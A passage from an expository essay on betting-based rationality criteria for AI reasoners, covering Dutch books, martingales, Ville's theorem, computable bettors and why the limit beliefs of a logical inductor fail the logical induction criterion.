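# Should Rationality Criteria for AI Reasoners Guard Only Against Computable Bettors?

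## Beliefs as prices, and what makes a bettor computable

A betting criterion of rationality treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. The reasoner assigns a probability to each statement in some collection and is willing to buy or sell bets at those prices. It counts as rational if no bettor can win an unlimited amount from it. This standard is generally too demanding if it must hold against every conceivable bettor and whatever turns out to be true, so a workable criterion has to relax it. One natural way is to exclude bettors whose strategies no computer program could carry out. Whether this is the right choice depends on which guarantees the reasoner keeps and whether the beliefs it eventually settles on can pass the same test.

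### Prices and Dutch books

The idea that people's bets reveal their beliefs comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed it in the 1920s and 1930s. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains it using a unit bet, which pays £1 if a statement is true and nothing otherwise. Someone believes the statement to degree x if they would buy the bet for up to £x and sell it for £x or more. People seldom value bets this precisely, but the rule gives probabilities a definite meaning.

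It also shows that some sets of probabilities are defective. In the same book's example, A and B cannot both be true, and an agent prices A at £0.40, B at £0.20 and "A or B" at £0.50. A bettor sells the agent tickets on A and on B, and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent. The agent pays £0.60 and receives £0.50.

| What happens | Ticket on A | Ticket on B | Ticket sold on "A or B" | Agent's total |
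|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | +0.60 | −0.20 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| B is true | −0.40 | +0.80 | −0.50 | −0.10 |
| neither is true | −0.40 | −0.20 | +0.50 | −0.10 |

Such a guaranteed loss is a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a paper on the probabilities that language models state, gives the general formula. If the agent holds sⱼ tickets on event Hⱼ at price qⱼ, with a negative number standing for tickets sold, its payoff in outcome θ is

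Π(θ) = Σⱼ sⱼ (1[θ ∈ Hⱼ] − qⱼ),

where the bracket equals 1 if Hⱼ happens in θ and 0 if it does not. A Dutch book exists when some choice of the sⱼ makes Π negative in every outcome. The size of the loss means little, since multiplying all the stakes by a thousand multiplies the loss by a thousand.

De Finetti called degrees of belief coherent when they admit no Dutch book. Coherence is equivalent to obeying the rules of probability: no price is below 0, whatever must be true has a price of 1, and prices add up for statements that exclude each other. The Dutch book theorem shows that any violation of these rules allows a set of bets that loses in every outcome, as in the table. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. The converse holds because, at prices that obey the rules,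 every bet has an expected payoff of zero, and so does any finite set of bets. A set that lost in every outcome would have a negative expected payoff.

The problem is the phrase "whatever must be true". In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The claim is either a mathematical truth or a falsehood, so a coherent reasoner must price it at exactly 1 or 0. A reasoner that has not done the calculation will sensibly price it at 0.10. A bettor who has done it then buys or sells accordingly and is certain to profit. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, say that the bookie only has to know one logical fact that the reasoner does not. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore requires knowing every logical truth, and no general procedure can tell which sentences those are.

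Checking prices for full coherence is hard even when there are only finitely many statements. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) cites an older result that this problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves it in time polynomial in the number of statements. If the bettor may combine only a fixed number k of statements in one book, the check takes polynomial time. Restricting bettors in this way gives a reasoner with limited time a feasible goal, which is to be safe from small books while staying exposed to large ones.

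### Worlds, measures and martingales

A Dutch book ends once the bets settle, but the criteria at issue here concern betting that never ends, so they require a description of everything that could ever be revealed. We call such a description a world and represent it as an infinite sequence of bits. In *Patterns and Probabilities*, Zaffora Blando (2020) offers several readings of such a sequence: it can record endless tosses of a coin, with 1 for heads, or it can record which properties on a list hold, with 1 for each that does. Sentences of arithmetic fit the second reading. If we number them, the nth bit is 1 if the nth sentence is true.

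A probability measure P on worlds assigns to each finite string s the probability P(s) that the world begins with s. The empty string has probability 1, and each string's probability splits between its two continuations, so P(s) = P(s0) + P(s1). These numbers determine the probability of every more complicated set of worlds the theory uses. For a fair coin, a string of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Once s has appeared, the price of a ticket on the next bit being 1 is the conditional probability P(1|s) = P(s1)/P(s).

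Jean Ville brought martingales into this setting in the 1930s to repair Richard von Mises's definition of a random sequence, and Claus-Peter Schnorr gave them an algorithmic form in the 1970s (Bienvenu, Shafer and Shen, *On the history of martingales in the study of randomness*, 2009). *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) describes a version of Ville's game in which the player bets some of their current capital before each toss of a fair coin, and so never goes into debt. The player doubles the stake if the guess is right and loses it if not.

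A strategy for this game determines how much money the player has after every possible string, so one can identify the strategy with a function d from strings to capital. The function is a martingale for P if it is never negative and, for every string s,

d(s) = P(0|s)·d(s0) + P(1|s)·d(s1).

If a bettor buys tickets at the posted prices, today's capital equals the average of tomorrow's two possible capitals, weighted by the reasoner's probabilities. Suppose a bettor with capital c spends a on tickets that the bit will be 1. At price p, that buys a/p tickets. The capital becomes c − a if the bit is 0 and c − a + a/p if it is 1. The average of these, weighted by 1 − p and p, is c.

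A bettor starts with capital 1 and always bets half its capital that the next toss will be 1, at the prices of a fair coin. Each 1 multiplies its capital by 1.5, and each 0 halves it. If the tosses come out 1, 1, 0, the capital goes from 1 to 1.5, to 2.25, and down to 1.125. After n tosses with k ones, it is 1.5ᵏ × 0.5ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In a world of all ones, the capital grows without bound. In a world that alternates 1, 0, 1, 0, it shrinks by a quarter every two tosses, toward zero. In general, it grows without bound whenever the long-run share of ones is above ln 2/ln 3, or about 63 percent.

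This bettor has no Dutch book, since it loses in many worlds. No martingale has one, because its average capital over all worlds, weighted by P, stays where it started. But a martingale can lose at most its initial 1, and in some worlds its gains can be unlimited. It exploits a reasoner when the actual world is one of those. Traders who borrow can be treated the same way if their credit has a limit. If a trader's running total at fair prices never drops below −b, adding b to it gives a martingale. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) uses this link to carry results between bounded-credit trading and martingales.

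### Three levels of computability

A bettor is a rule that reads the prices and the bits so far and returns a set of bets. The rule is **computable** if some program carries it out and always halts with the answer. If the answer is a real number, the program must compute it to any requested precision. The half-stake bettor, for example, is computable because a program can count the ones and output the exact fraction. As Svozil notes, such a program must act after finitely many steps on every input, but it may not meet a trading deadline.

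A number or function is **lower semicomputable** if a program can approach it from below through estimates that never decrease, even though there may be no way to compute how close they are. Zaffora Blando uses the standard example, Chaitin's halting probability Ω. This is the probability that a universal computer halts when its program is made of random bits, where no halting program is the beginning of another. A program can approach Ω by running all programs side by side and adding 2⁻ⁿ to a running total whenever one of length n halts. The total rises towards Ω, but no program can compute how much the programs still running will add, because that would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A martingale can be lower semicomputable too. If the bettor's capital passes a given mark, a program can eventually confirm it, but there may be no program that can compute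 what the bettor should stake next.

Being **limit-computable** is a weaker condition still. A program issues an endless series of guesses that converge to the right value, but the guesses may move both up and down, and nothing signals when they have settled. Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction provides an example. Solomonoff weighted each string by the probability that a universal computer, fed random bits, produces output beginning with it. These weights are lower semicomputable, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) explains that they are universal in the sense that they are at least a constant fraction of any other lower semicomputable weighting. Predicting the next bit, however, requires dividing one weight by another. The estimates of both weights keep rising, so their ratio can move in either direction. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) reports that the predictions are therefore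 limit-computable, but that no program approximates them from below or from above. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), an ordinary machine can approach nothing harder than this. Anything harder requires an oracle for the halting problem.

Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that no coherent probabilities on the sentences of arithmetic are computable. Coherent here means that every theorem of Peano arithmetic gets probability 1 and that probabilities add up over sentences that provably exclude each other. Suppose a program did compute such probabilities. A program could then go through the sentences in order and mark each one true or false, keeping the joint probability of its answers positive, because it can recognise a positive probability after finitely many steps. The answers would form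 a complete and consistent theory extending Peano arithmetic, and by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no program can list such a theory. Coherent probabilities can't be approximated from below either, because the probability of a sentence is 1 minus that of its negation, so approximating both from below would make both computable.

Limit-computable coherent probabilities exist. One construction goes through the sentences one by one and accepts each unless the axioms and the sentences already accepted refute it. A program can guess "not refuted" and revise the guess if it finds a refutation. This yields only zeros and ones, but averaging several such assignments yields probabilities in between. Mercier and colleagues criticize their own construction because nobody can say at any finite stage how far off the current guess is. They write that "a miss here is as good as a mile." This is a fair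 objection to using such probabilities to make decisions today, but a weaker objection to using them to describe the beliefs a reasoner is approaching.

### What a criterion can restrict

A reasoner with coherent prices is safe from Dutch books, but some bettor can still exploit it in some world. For every world, there is a bettor who always stakes all its capital on that world's next bit. After n bits of that world, the bettor's capital has grown by a factor of 1/P(s), where s is the string of those n bits. At fair-coin prices this factor is 2ⁿ. A reasoner that no bettor could exploit in any world would therefore have to give every individual world positive probability. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many worlds and only countably many can have positive probability.

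One of three ways to weaken a criterion is to restrict **the bettors**. The logical induction criterion of Garrabrant and colleagues, for instance, admits only traders whose strategies a program can generate in polynomial time. Admitting only computable bettors excludes the bettor who follows an uncomputable world bit by bit. It still admits those who bet on an unbroken run of ones or on the binary digits of π, so a reasoner that keeps quoting fair-coin prices remains exploitable in those worlds. Two theorems by Svozil show how evenly matched computable traders and computable market prices are. For every computable trader whose program outputs exact positions, there is a computable price path on which it never makes a profit, and for every computable price path that keeps moving, there is a computable trader who profits at each step.

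A criterion can restrict **the worlds** in which a gain counts. It might exclude a gain if the reasoner assigns probability zero to the set of all worlds where the gain occurs. Or it might count a gain only in worlds that some program or formula can describe.

A criterion can also restrict **what counts as a gain**. De Finetti required a loss in every outcome, while exploitation requires bounded risk and unbounded winnings in the actual world. Some differences of this kind turn out not to matter, such as whether the bettor's capital tends to infinity or only reaches ever higher peaks with crashes in between. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* describes how a bettor of the second kind can set aside part of its money at each new peak and keep betting with the rest, so that its capital also tends to infinity. Other differences, such as how fast the winnings must grow, are harder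 to eliminate.

All of this also depends on what the reasoner does with its prices as facts come in. Vovk and Shafer (2003), in *Kolmogorov's contributions to the foundations of probability*, model the exchange as a game with three players. In each round Forecaster announces a price mₙ for the next outcome, Skeptic buys Mₙ tickets (a negative number means selling), and Reality reveals the outcome xₙ. Skeptic's capital changes from Kₙ₋₁ to

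Kₙ = Kₙ₋₁ + Mₙ(xₙ − mₙ).

Forecaster sets each price after seeing the earlier outcomes. A reasoner that updates plays this role by quoting P(1|s), where s is the string revealed so far, whereas a reasoner with frozen prices quotes the same price for a given bit every day, regardless of what has been revealed.

Updating prices can make a drastic difference to what a bettor can win. Let P give probability one half to the world of all ones and one half to the world of all zeros, so every bit has an initial price of 0.5. An updating reasoner sees the first bit, say a 1, and moves the price of each later bit to 1. A bettor who never goes into debt can double its money on the first bit but can gain nothing after that in either world. If the prices stay frozen at 0.5, a bettor can wait for the first bit, stake everything on its repetition, and double its capital on every bit from then on, in both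 worlds. The frozen prices fail because they are out of date, even though they come from a valid probability measure and no finite set of bets placed before the first bit makes a Dutch book against them.

Frozen prices matter because if a reasoner's changing probabilities converge, the values they converge to, its limit beliefs, are fixed. Testing whether limit beliefs meet the criterion means letting bettors trade against them day after day as new bits or theorems arrive, without the reasoner being able to escape exploitation by moving its prices in time.

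## Ville's theorem: where a bettor can win without limit

A reasoner that updates a fixed prior P quotes the price P(1|s) after every string s. Jean Ville proved that a single bettor can win without limit at these prices in every world in a set if and only if P gives that set probability zero. He announced the result for fair coin tosses without proof in 1936 and published a proof in 1939. Bienvenu and colleagues report that the mathematician William Feller, in a two-sentence review of the announcement, made it clear he could not see why Ville wanted to prove such a thing.

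### The chance of a large gain

Half of the theorem rests on a bound now known as Ville's inequality. If d is a martingale for P that starts at 1, then for every c ≥ 1

P(d reaches c at some time) ≤ 1/c.

For the proof, suppose the bettor stops betting as soon as its capital reaches c. All its bets are at fair prices, so its average capital after n rounds, weighted by P, is still 1. Let qₙ be the probability that its capital has reached c by round n. The bettor holds at least c in the worlds where this has happened and at least 0 in the others, so the average is at least c·qₙ, and therefore qₙ ≤ 1/c. As n increases, qₙ rises to the probability that the capital ever reaches c, so that probability is also at most 1/c.

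Suppose c = 20. If the bits follow P, a bettor who starts with £1 has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding £20, however long it plays. At fair-coin prices, a bettor can have exactly this chance by always staking either all its money or just enough to reach £20, whichever is less. After four straight wins it has £16 and stakes £4; if it loses that bet, it has £12 and stakes £8. With probability 1 it finishes with either £20 or nothing, and since its average capital stays at £1, its chance of finishing with £20 must be 5 percent.

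*Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), a survey, notes that Ville called this the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who keeps playing to win the casino's whole capital will rarely succeed. Statisticians use the inequality to test a hypothesis by betting against it and rejecting it if their capital ever reaches 20 times the starting amount. They will reject a true hypothesis at most 5 percent of the time, even if they check after every observation.

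### What happens to the bettor when the prices are right

The inequality limits how high the capital is likely to climb but does not determine where it ends up. Wang, Agrawal and Ramdas (2026) answer this in *Almost sure null bankruptcy of testing-by-betting strategies* for independent outcomes Xₙ between 0 and 1 that all follow the same distribution, with the posted price m equal to their true mean. A bettor who buys λₙ tickets per pound of capital multiplies its capital by 1 + λₙ(Xₙ − m) in round n. The half-stake bettor of the previous section has λₙ = 1 and m = 1/2, which gives factors of 1.5 and 0.5.

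Under their criterion, with probability 1, the capital tends to zero if the sum of the λₙ² is infinite or if the bettor at some point stakes everything and loses, and otherwise it converges to a positive amount. The squares appear because gaining a fraction a and then losing the same fraction leaves 1 − a² of the capital. Repeated fair bets of a constant fraction therefore drive the capital to zero, and the bettor keeps a positive amount in the limit only if the fractions it stakes shrink quickly enough.

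The best-known strategies do not shrink λₙ that quickly. One of them, the Krichevsky-Trofimov strategy, sets λₙ in proportion to the average amount by which past outcomes have exceeded m. If the true mean is anything other than m, the strategy's capital grows to infinity. If the mean is m, the average excess is typically of order 1/√n, so λₙ² is typically of order 1/n, and the sum of 1/n over all n is infinite. But the average excess keeps passing close to zero, which makes some of the λₙ² terms much smaller than 1/n. Wang and colleagues found no existing theorem that covered this case, so they proved that a sum of non-negative terms that are typically at least of order 1/n diverges with probability 1.

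A bettor can avoid ruin by holding back some cash. If it divides its money among strategies that each use a constant λ, its capital at the right price tends to the share it assigned to λ = 0, so a bettor that keeps a tenth in cash ends with a tenth. Holding cash reduces its winnings when the price is wrong. Whenever this bettor has W, one that also invests the tenth in the other strategies has (W − 0.1)/0.9, which is more than W once W exceeds 1. Wang and colleagues extend the comparison to every strategy that can guarantee, before each round, that its capital will stay above a fixed floor. It remains open whether all good strategies go bankrupt at the right price, since capital can also stay above a floor without any guarantee.

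A reasoner with the right prices thus does better than Ville's inequality alone implies, because the standard challengers eventually lose everything to it. The result covers only independent, identically distributed outcomes, so it does not extend to every prior whose predictions change with observed outcomes.

### A bettor for every null set

By Ville's theorem, a set A of worlds is null, meaning P gives it probability zero, if and only if some martingale for P grows to infinity in every world in A.

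One direction follows from the inequality. If such a martingale starts at 1, its capital passes every level c in every world in A. The probability of A is then at most 1/c for every c, so it is zero.

The other direction requires building a bettor, which is easiest to see with finitely many tosses. *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* shows that if a target set contains a fraction ε of all N-bit strings, some bettor multiplies its money by 1/ε on every string in the set. For example, if the target is three fair tosses that all come out alike, two of the eight strings qualify, so ε = 1/4. The bettor skips the first toss, then stakes everything on each of the next two tosses matching it, so it turns £1 into £4 on both 000 and 111. Its capital always equals the target's probability given the tosses so far, divided by ε. In effect, it spends its pound on tickets that pay £1 each if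 the target occurs.

For infinite worlds the tickets are on open sets. An open set consists of all worlds that begin with one of the strings on some list, so once a listed string has appeared, the world is certain to belong to the set. If A is null, then for each n = 1, 2, 3, … there is an open set Uₙ that contains A and has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ. This follows from the way probability theory extends P from strings to more complicated sets. Now let

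dₙ(s) = P(Uₙ|s),

the probability that the world lies in Uₙ given that it begins with s. This is a martingale, because the probability of Uₙ after s is the average of its probabilities after s0 and s1, weighted by the chances of a 0 and a 1. It starts at 2⁻ⁿ or less. In any world in Uₙ it reaches 1 when a listed string appears, and it stays there. The bettor we want combines all of these:

d(s) = P(U₁|s) + P(U₂|s) + P(U₃|s) + …

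The starting capital is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A world in A lies in every Uₙ, so for any k, the first k terms eventually all equal 1, and from then on the capital is at least k. The capital therefore tends to infinity in every world in A. The sum is also finite after every string s of positive probability, because the average capital never exceeds 1 and so d(s) ≤ 1/P(s).

This bettor does not need a market in tickets on Uₙ. By holding d(s1) − d(s0) tickets on the next bit being 1, it moves its capital from d(s) to d(s1) if that bit is 1 and to d(s0) if it is 0.

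For a fair coin, let A contain only the world of all ones, and let Uₙ be the set of worlds that begin with n ones. After k ones, the first k terms equal 1 and the rest are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the capital is k + 1. If the next bit is 1, the capital rises to k + 2. If it is 0, the capital falls to k and stays there. Ville's theorem guarantees an unlimited gain but not a fast one, and a bettor who stakes everything on ones would have 2ᵏ after k ones.

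Strings of probability zero need separate treatment, because a ticket on a bit with probability zero is free. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, avoid this by assuming that P gives every finite string positive probability, as we do from here on.

A version of the theorem also covers sets with positive probability. *A composite generalization of Ville's martingale theorem using e-processes* (Ruf, Larsson and colleagues, 2022) states that a set has probability at most a if and only if some martingale that starts at 1 exceeds every level below 1/a throughout the set. The probability of an event therefore determines how much a bettor can be sure of making if the event happens. If the probability is 0.01, the bettor can multiply its starting money by any factor below 100, and if the probability is zero, there is no limit.

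### Turning high peaks into lasting gains

The capital of the bettor built above tends to infinity. The earlier savings argument turns a bettor whose capital is merely unbounded into one whose capital tends to infinity.

*Separations of non-monotonic randomness notions* (2009) uses a simple savings rule. The new bettor divides its capital between a savings account and an active account, and stakes the same fractions of the active account as the original bettor stakes of its capital. Whenever the active account reaches 2 or more, the new bettor moves half of it into savings and never bets that money again. After m transfers, the active account holds the original bettor's capital divided by 2ᵐ. If the original bettor's capital is unbounded in some world, then after any number of transfers the active account eventually reaches 2 again and triggers another. Each transfer adds at least 1 to the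 savings, so the new bettor's total capital tends to infinity.

At fair-coin prices the active account is always below 2 after any transfer, so the bettor's total never falls by more than 2 from an earlier value. *Randomness and Differentiability* (2011) calls this the savings property and notes that if the original martingale is computable, the saving version can be computable too. However, the saving version's winnings can grow more slowly. It stakes less than 2 in each round, so it gains less than 2 per round even if the original bettor doubles its money every time. This difference matters for a rationality criterion based on how fast winnings grow, but not for one based only on whether they are unlimited.

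The argument also depends on arbitrarily small bets. Barmpalias and Fang (2018), in *Granularity of wagers in games and the possibility of saving*, describe a result by Jason Teutsch about casinos that accept only whole-number bets. In one such casino a bettor can win without limit, but anyone who tries to withdraw an unlimited amount goes bankrupt. The saver has to scale its bets down after each withdrawal, and a minimum bet prevents this. Barmpalias and Fang show that saving works again if the minimum shrinks fast enough as play goes on.

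### Reasoners with more than one prior

Some reasoners commit only to a set of measures. For instance, they may believe that the bits are tosses of a coin but have no view about its bias. To refute such a reasoner, a bettor must win against every measure in the set at once, and an ordinary martingale usually can't do this. If two measures assign different probabilities to the next bit, no nonzero bet on that bit is fair under both. If the set includes every possible bias, the only martingales common to all the measures are constants.

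Ruf and colleagues use e-processes instead. An e-process is a non-negative quantity Eₜ, calculated from the bits so far, whose average when we stop is at most 1 under every measure in the set, whatever stopping rule we use. Equivalently, for each measure there is a martingale that starts at 1 and never falls below Eₜ. We can imagine the bettor playing a separate game against each measure and always having at least Eₜ in every game.

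For the coins of unknown bias, let Q be a measure under which each bit differs from the one before with probability 0.9, and let E(s) be Q(s) divided by the highest probability that any coin assigns to s. For each coin P, the ratio Q(s)/P(s) is a martingale for P that starts at 1, and E(s) never exceeds this ratio. In the world 0, 1, 0, 1, … the best-fitting coin is fair or nearly fair, and E grows by about 80 percent per toss. The bettor therefore wins without limit against every coin at once, although no non-constant process is a martingale for all of them.

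Ville's theorem does not carry over to a set of measures if "null" is simply replaced with "null under every measure in the set". Ruf and colleagues give a counterexample based on the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so frequent that averages of independent draws never converge. Replacing every value beyond some cutoff with the cutoff makes the averages converge, so each of these truncated distributions gives probability zero to the event that they don't. But however extreme the draws have been so far, some truncated distribution with a large enough cutoff fits them as well as the Cauchy distribution does. No bettor playing against the whole set of truncated distributions can therefore win without limit on every sequence whose averages fail to converge.

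The right notion of smallness uses alarms. An alarm is a rule that may go off at some point, depending on the bits so far, and it covers A if it goes off in every world in A. Ruf and colleagues define

ν(A) = the infimum, over all alarms that cover A, of sup P(the alarm goes off),

where the supremum runs over the measures in the set. They prove that ν(A) = 0 if and only if some e-process tends to infinity throughout A. The construction resembles Ville's. For each n, choose an alarm that covers A and has probability at most 2⁻ⁿ under every measure, and let Eₜ be the number of alarms that have gone off by time t. Its average is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1, and in A every alarm goes off eventually. With a single measure P, ν(A) equals P(A), and the worlds where the nth alarm goes off form the open set Uₙ.

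A bettor can exploit a reasoner with a single prior on exactly the sets that the reasoner considers impossible. For a reasoner with many priors, the exploitable sets and the impossible sets can differ, so a criterion has to specify whether it ignores all sets that are null under every prior or only those with ν(A) = 0.

### Between an impossible criterion and an empty one

For a reasoner that updates a single prior, Ville's theorem leads to a dilemma. Suppose first that the criterion counts every bettor and every world. As we saw, every prior then fails in all but countably many worlds, so improving the prior does not help. The only safe worlds are those with positive probability. In a world with probability p > 0, a bettor who starts with 1 can never hold more than 1/p.

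Vovk and Shafer show that a forecaster who abandons the fixed prior and sets each price in any way at all still loses to some bettor in some world. The bettor always buys enough tickets on the cheaper outcome to double its capital if that outcome occurs, and in some world the cheaper outcome occurs every time. Vovk and Shafer trace this argument back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. They also prove a converse, that for any single betting strategy there is a world in which it never makes a profit because every bit goes against its bet.

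Suppose the criterion counts a bettor's winnings only if the worlds where they are unlimited have positive probability under the reasoner's own prior. By Ville's inequality, those worlds always have probability zero, so every coherent prior passes and the criterion requires nothing beyond coherence. For example, a reasoner might be convinced that each bit is independently 1 with probability 0.999. In the world of all zeros, it keeps selling bets on 0 for a tenth of a penny per pound of payout, and a bettor can multiply its capital by a thousand each round. These winnings don't count, because the prior gives probability zero to the set of worlds where the long-run share of ones is anything but 99.9 percent.

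The criterion is supposed to judge the prior, so we cannot use the prior to dismiss a bettor's winnings in worlds the reasoner considers impossible. Vovk and Shafer treat the claim that no bettor will grow infinitely rich as a hypothesis about the real world, to be adopted only provisionally, when we trust a forecaster. On this view, a bettor's growing fortune is evidence against the forecaster, and using the prior to choose which fortunes count excludes that evidence.

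A useful restriction has to fall between these extremes, as Ville's own proposal does. Ville's *Summary of the scientific work of Mr. Jean Ville (May 1955)*, published in English in 2009, recalls that he proposed admitting only martingales that one can state in a given language, of which there are countably many. The computable martingales are also countable. Given any countable list of bettors, a new bettor can assign a share 2⁻ⁱ of its capital to the ith strategy. The new bettor wins without limit wherever any listed bettor does, so by Ville's inequality the worlds where some listed bettor wins without limit together form a null set. Every prior therefore assigns probability 1 to the worlds where no listed bettor wins without limit against it. The criterion still has content, since a computable bettor can, for instance, exploit fair-coin prices in the world of all ones.

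Ville proved that any countable list of bettors who only select which outcomes to count will miss some null sets. Vovk and Shafer point out that if the list of strategies is too long, averaging over it loses practical relevance. The twentieth strategy gets less than a millionth of the capital, so it must multiply its share about a millionfold just to match the combined bettor's starting capital.

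## The logical induction criterion and why its own limit fails it

The logical induction criterion follows Ville's proposal and admits only a countable list of bettors, the polynomial-time traders. The reasoner in Ville's theorem works from a fixed prior, but a logical inductor revises its prices on sentences as theorems arrive and as it computes for longer. These prices converge to coherent limit beliefs. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* (Diffractor, 2018) shows that the limit beliefs themselves fail the criterion, because a very simple trader on the list could exploit a reasoner that posted them as fixed prices.

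### Prices, theorems and plausible worlds

In *History of the Development of Logical Induction* (2018), Scott Garrabrant traces the criterion to a walk to work in February 2016. Garrabrant had been looking for probabilities that become coherent in the limit and also match the right frequencies on sentences whose truth looks random to any fast program. Both properties turned out to follow from a single condition, that no gambler who starts with finite wealth, sees the probabilities each day and bets whenever they want should be able to reach infinite returns.

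In the criterion as Garrabrant and colleagues published it, the reasoner's beliefs form a **market**, a computable sequence of price lists P₁, P₂, …. On day n the reasoner will buy or sell shares in a sentence φ at the price Pₙ(φ), a rational number between 0 and 1. A share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A **deductive process** runs alongside the market. It is a program that outputs a finite set Dₙ of sentences on day n and never withdraws any. The standard example outputs all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters.

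A world assigns a truth value to every sentence. It is **plausible** on day n if it makes every sentence in Dₙ true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This is a weak requirement, since a world can make both "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and "the 87,653rd digit of π is odd" true until the process outputs something that rules out the combination. If the process eventually outputs every theorem of a theory, the worlds that stay plausible forever are exactly those consistent with the theory. For Peano arithmetic, these include worlds in which Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, because by Gödel's second theorem it cannot prove its own consistency.

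A **trader** is a program that issues orders each day, with time polynomial in n to write the orders for day n. Each order is a formula that turns the prices so far into a number of shares. The market supplies the prices, so the trader does not have to compute them. The formula must be continuous, so a trader cannot switch abruptly from selling to buying when a price crosses a threshold. Continuity makes it possible to construct prices that no trader on the list can exploit. For example, a trader may order min(k, 1/p) shares at price p, which costs at most $1. The cap k keeps the order finite when the price is zero.

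### What counts as exploitation

If a trader buys x shares of φ on day i, its value in a world W changes by x(W(φ) − Pᵢ(φ)), where W(φ) is 1 if φ is true in W and 0 if not. Let Vₙ(W) be the sum of these changes over all trades up to day n. The trader exploits the market if the set

{Vₙ(W) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n}

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A market is a logical inductor for a deductive process if no polynomial-time trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a computable one.

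Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the process outputs the sentence on day 10, the trader's lowest possible value before then is −$4.50. From day 10 on, the sentence is true in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead on day 10 and $50 ahead on day 100.

A trader can also profit from shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at $0.20 and ten of ψ at $0.30, spending $5. Once the process outputs "φ or ψ", at least one of the two lots is worth $10 in every plausible world, so the trader is at least $5 ahead, even though no theorem will ever settle which lot that is. The definition counts this as profit because it values unsettled shares by what they would be worth in each plausible world, without requiring a payout.

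### Why the prices converge to coherent beliefs

The criterion forces each price to converge. Suppose the price of φ kept falling below 0.40 and rising above 0.60. A trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making more than $0.20 each time while risking less than $0.40. Garrabrant and colleagues replace the abrupt decisions in this strategy with continuous ones and show that the trader still exploits the market.

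Similar traders could exploit the market if its limit P∞ were incoherent. If the price of a theorem settled at 0.90, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day at a profit of about $0.10. If the prices of two incompatible sentences did not sum to the price of their disjunction, a trader could repeat the same Dutch book every day. The criterion rules out such exploitation, so P∞ is a probability measure on the worlds consistent with the theory.

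All these traders profit in every plausible world. Diffractor distinguishes this no-arbitrage side of the criterion from an "Occamian" side, which stops the market from severely underpricing anything. Let Con(PA) be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and suppose a market gives it a price of 0. A trader can take a free share every day and have n shares on day n. No theorem will ever settle the bet in the trader's favor or show that the market was wrong. The trader's holdings grow in value without bound only in the plausible worlds where Con(PA) is true, but that is enough for the trader to exploit the market. A logical inductor therefore gives every undecidable sentence a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

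### Diffractor's trader

The limit beliefs do not count as a market, because a market's prices must be computable and no coherent probabilities on the sentences of arithmetic are. But exploitation is defined for any sequence of prices, including one that repeats P∞ every day, so we can still ask whether a polynomial-time trader can exploit the limit beliefs. In the earlier example with two constant worlds, each new bit made the prices out of date. The deductive process cannot do that to the limit beliefs, because they already give every theorem probability 1.

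Diffractor's trader bets on an infinite sequence of bits that the deductive process never settles. For each finite string, one sentence says that the sequence begins with that string, and exactly one string of each length is correct. The trader goes through the strings in order of length. Each day it sells everything it holds and spends $1 on shares of the next string's sentence.

At frozen fair-coin prices, a share in a string of length m costs $2⁻ᵐ, so $1 buys 2ᵐ shares. The trader spends 14 days on the 14 strings of length 1 to 3.

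| Days | String bought | Shares for $1 | Value in a world that begins 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0, 1 | 2 | −1, +1 |
| 3–6 | 00, 01, 10, 11 | 4 | −1, −1, +3, −1 |
| 7–14 | 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111 | 8 | +7 on day 12, −1 on the other seven days |

The trader's value in this world is −1 on 11 of the days and +1, +3 and +7 once each. Any other world has the same values on different days. Each sale recovers exactly the dollar the trader spent the day before, so the value never falls below −1. At length m the value peaks at 2ᵐ − 1, which has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market.

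The proof for other frozen prices is almost as short. If the prices are incoherent, a trader can repeat the same arbitrage every day. If they are coherent, the prices of the 2ᵐ strings of length m add up to 1, so at least one string costs 2⁻ᵐ or less. If the trader buys 2ᵐ shares of that string, its holdings, net of cost, are worth at least 2ᵐ − 1 in the worlds that begin with the string. The trader can do this with capped orders if the cap rises with the day, since it never needs more than 2ᵐ shares on the days for length m. Therefore, no constant sequence of prices can satisfy the criterion.

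The gains can also occur in a single world. If we start with the empty string and always add whichever bit gives the lower-priced string, the price at least halves each time, so the trader's peaks grow without bound in the world this path defines.

The definition does not even require this, because it puts the values from all days and all plausible worlds into one set. For example, a trader facing fair-coin prices might resell daily and buy only the strings 10, 110, 1110 and so on. At most one of these strings is right in any one world, so the trader's value peaks at most once there. But the peaks of different worlds have no common upper bound, so this trader also counts as an exploiter.

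### A tree of sentences that no proof can prune

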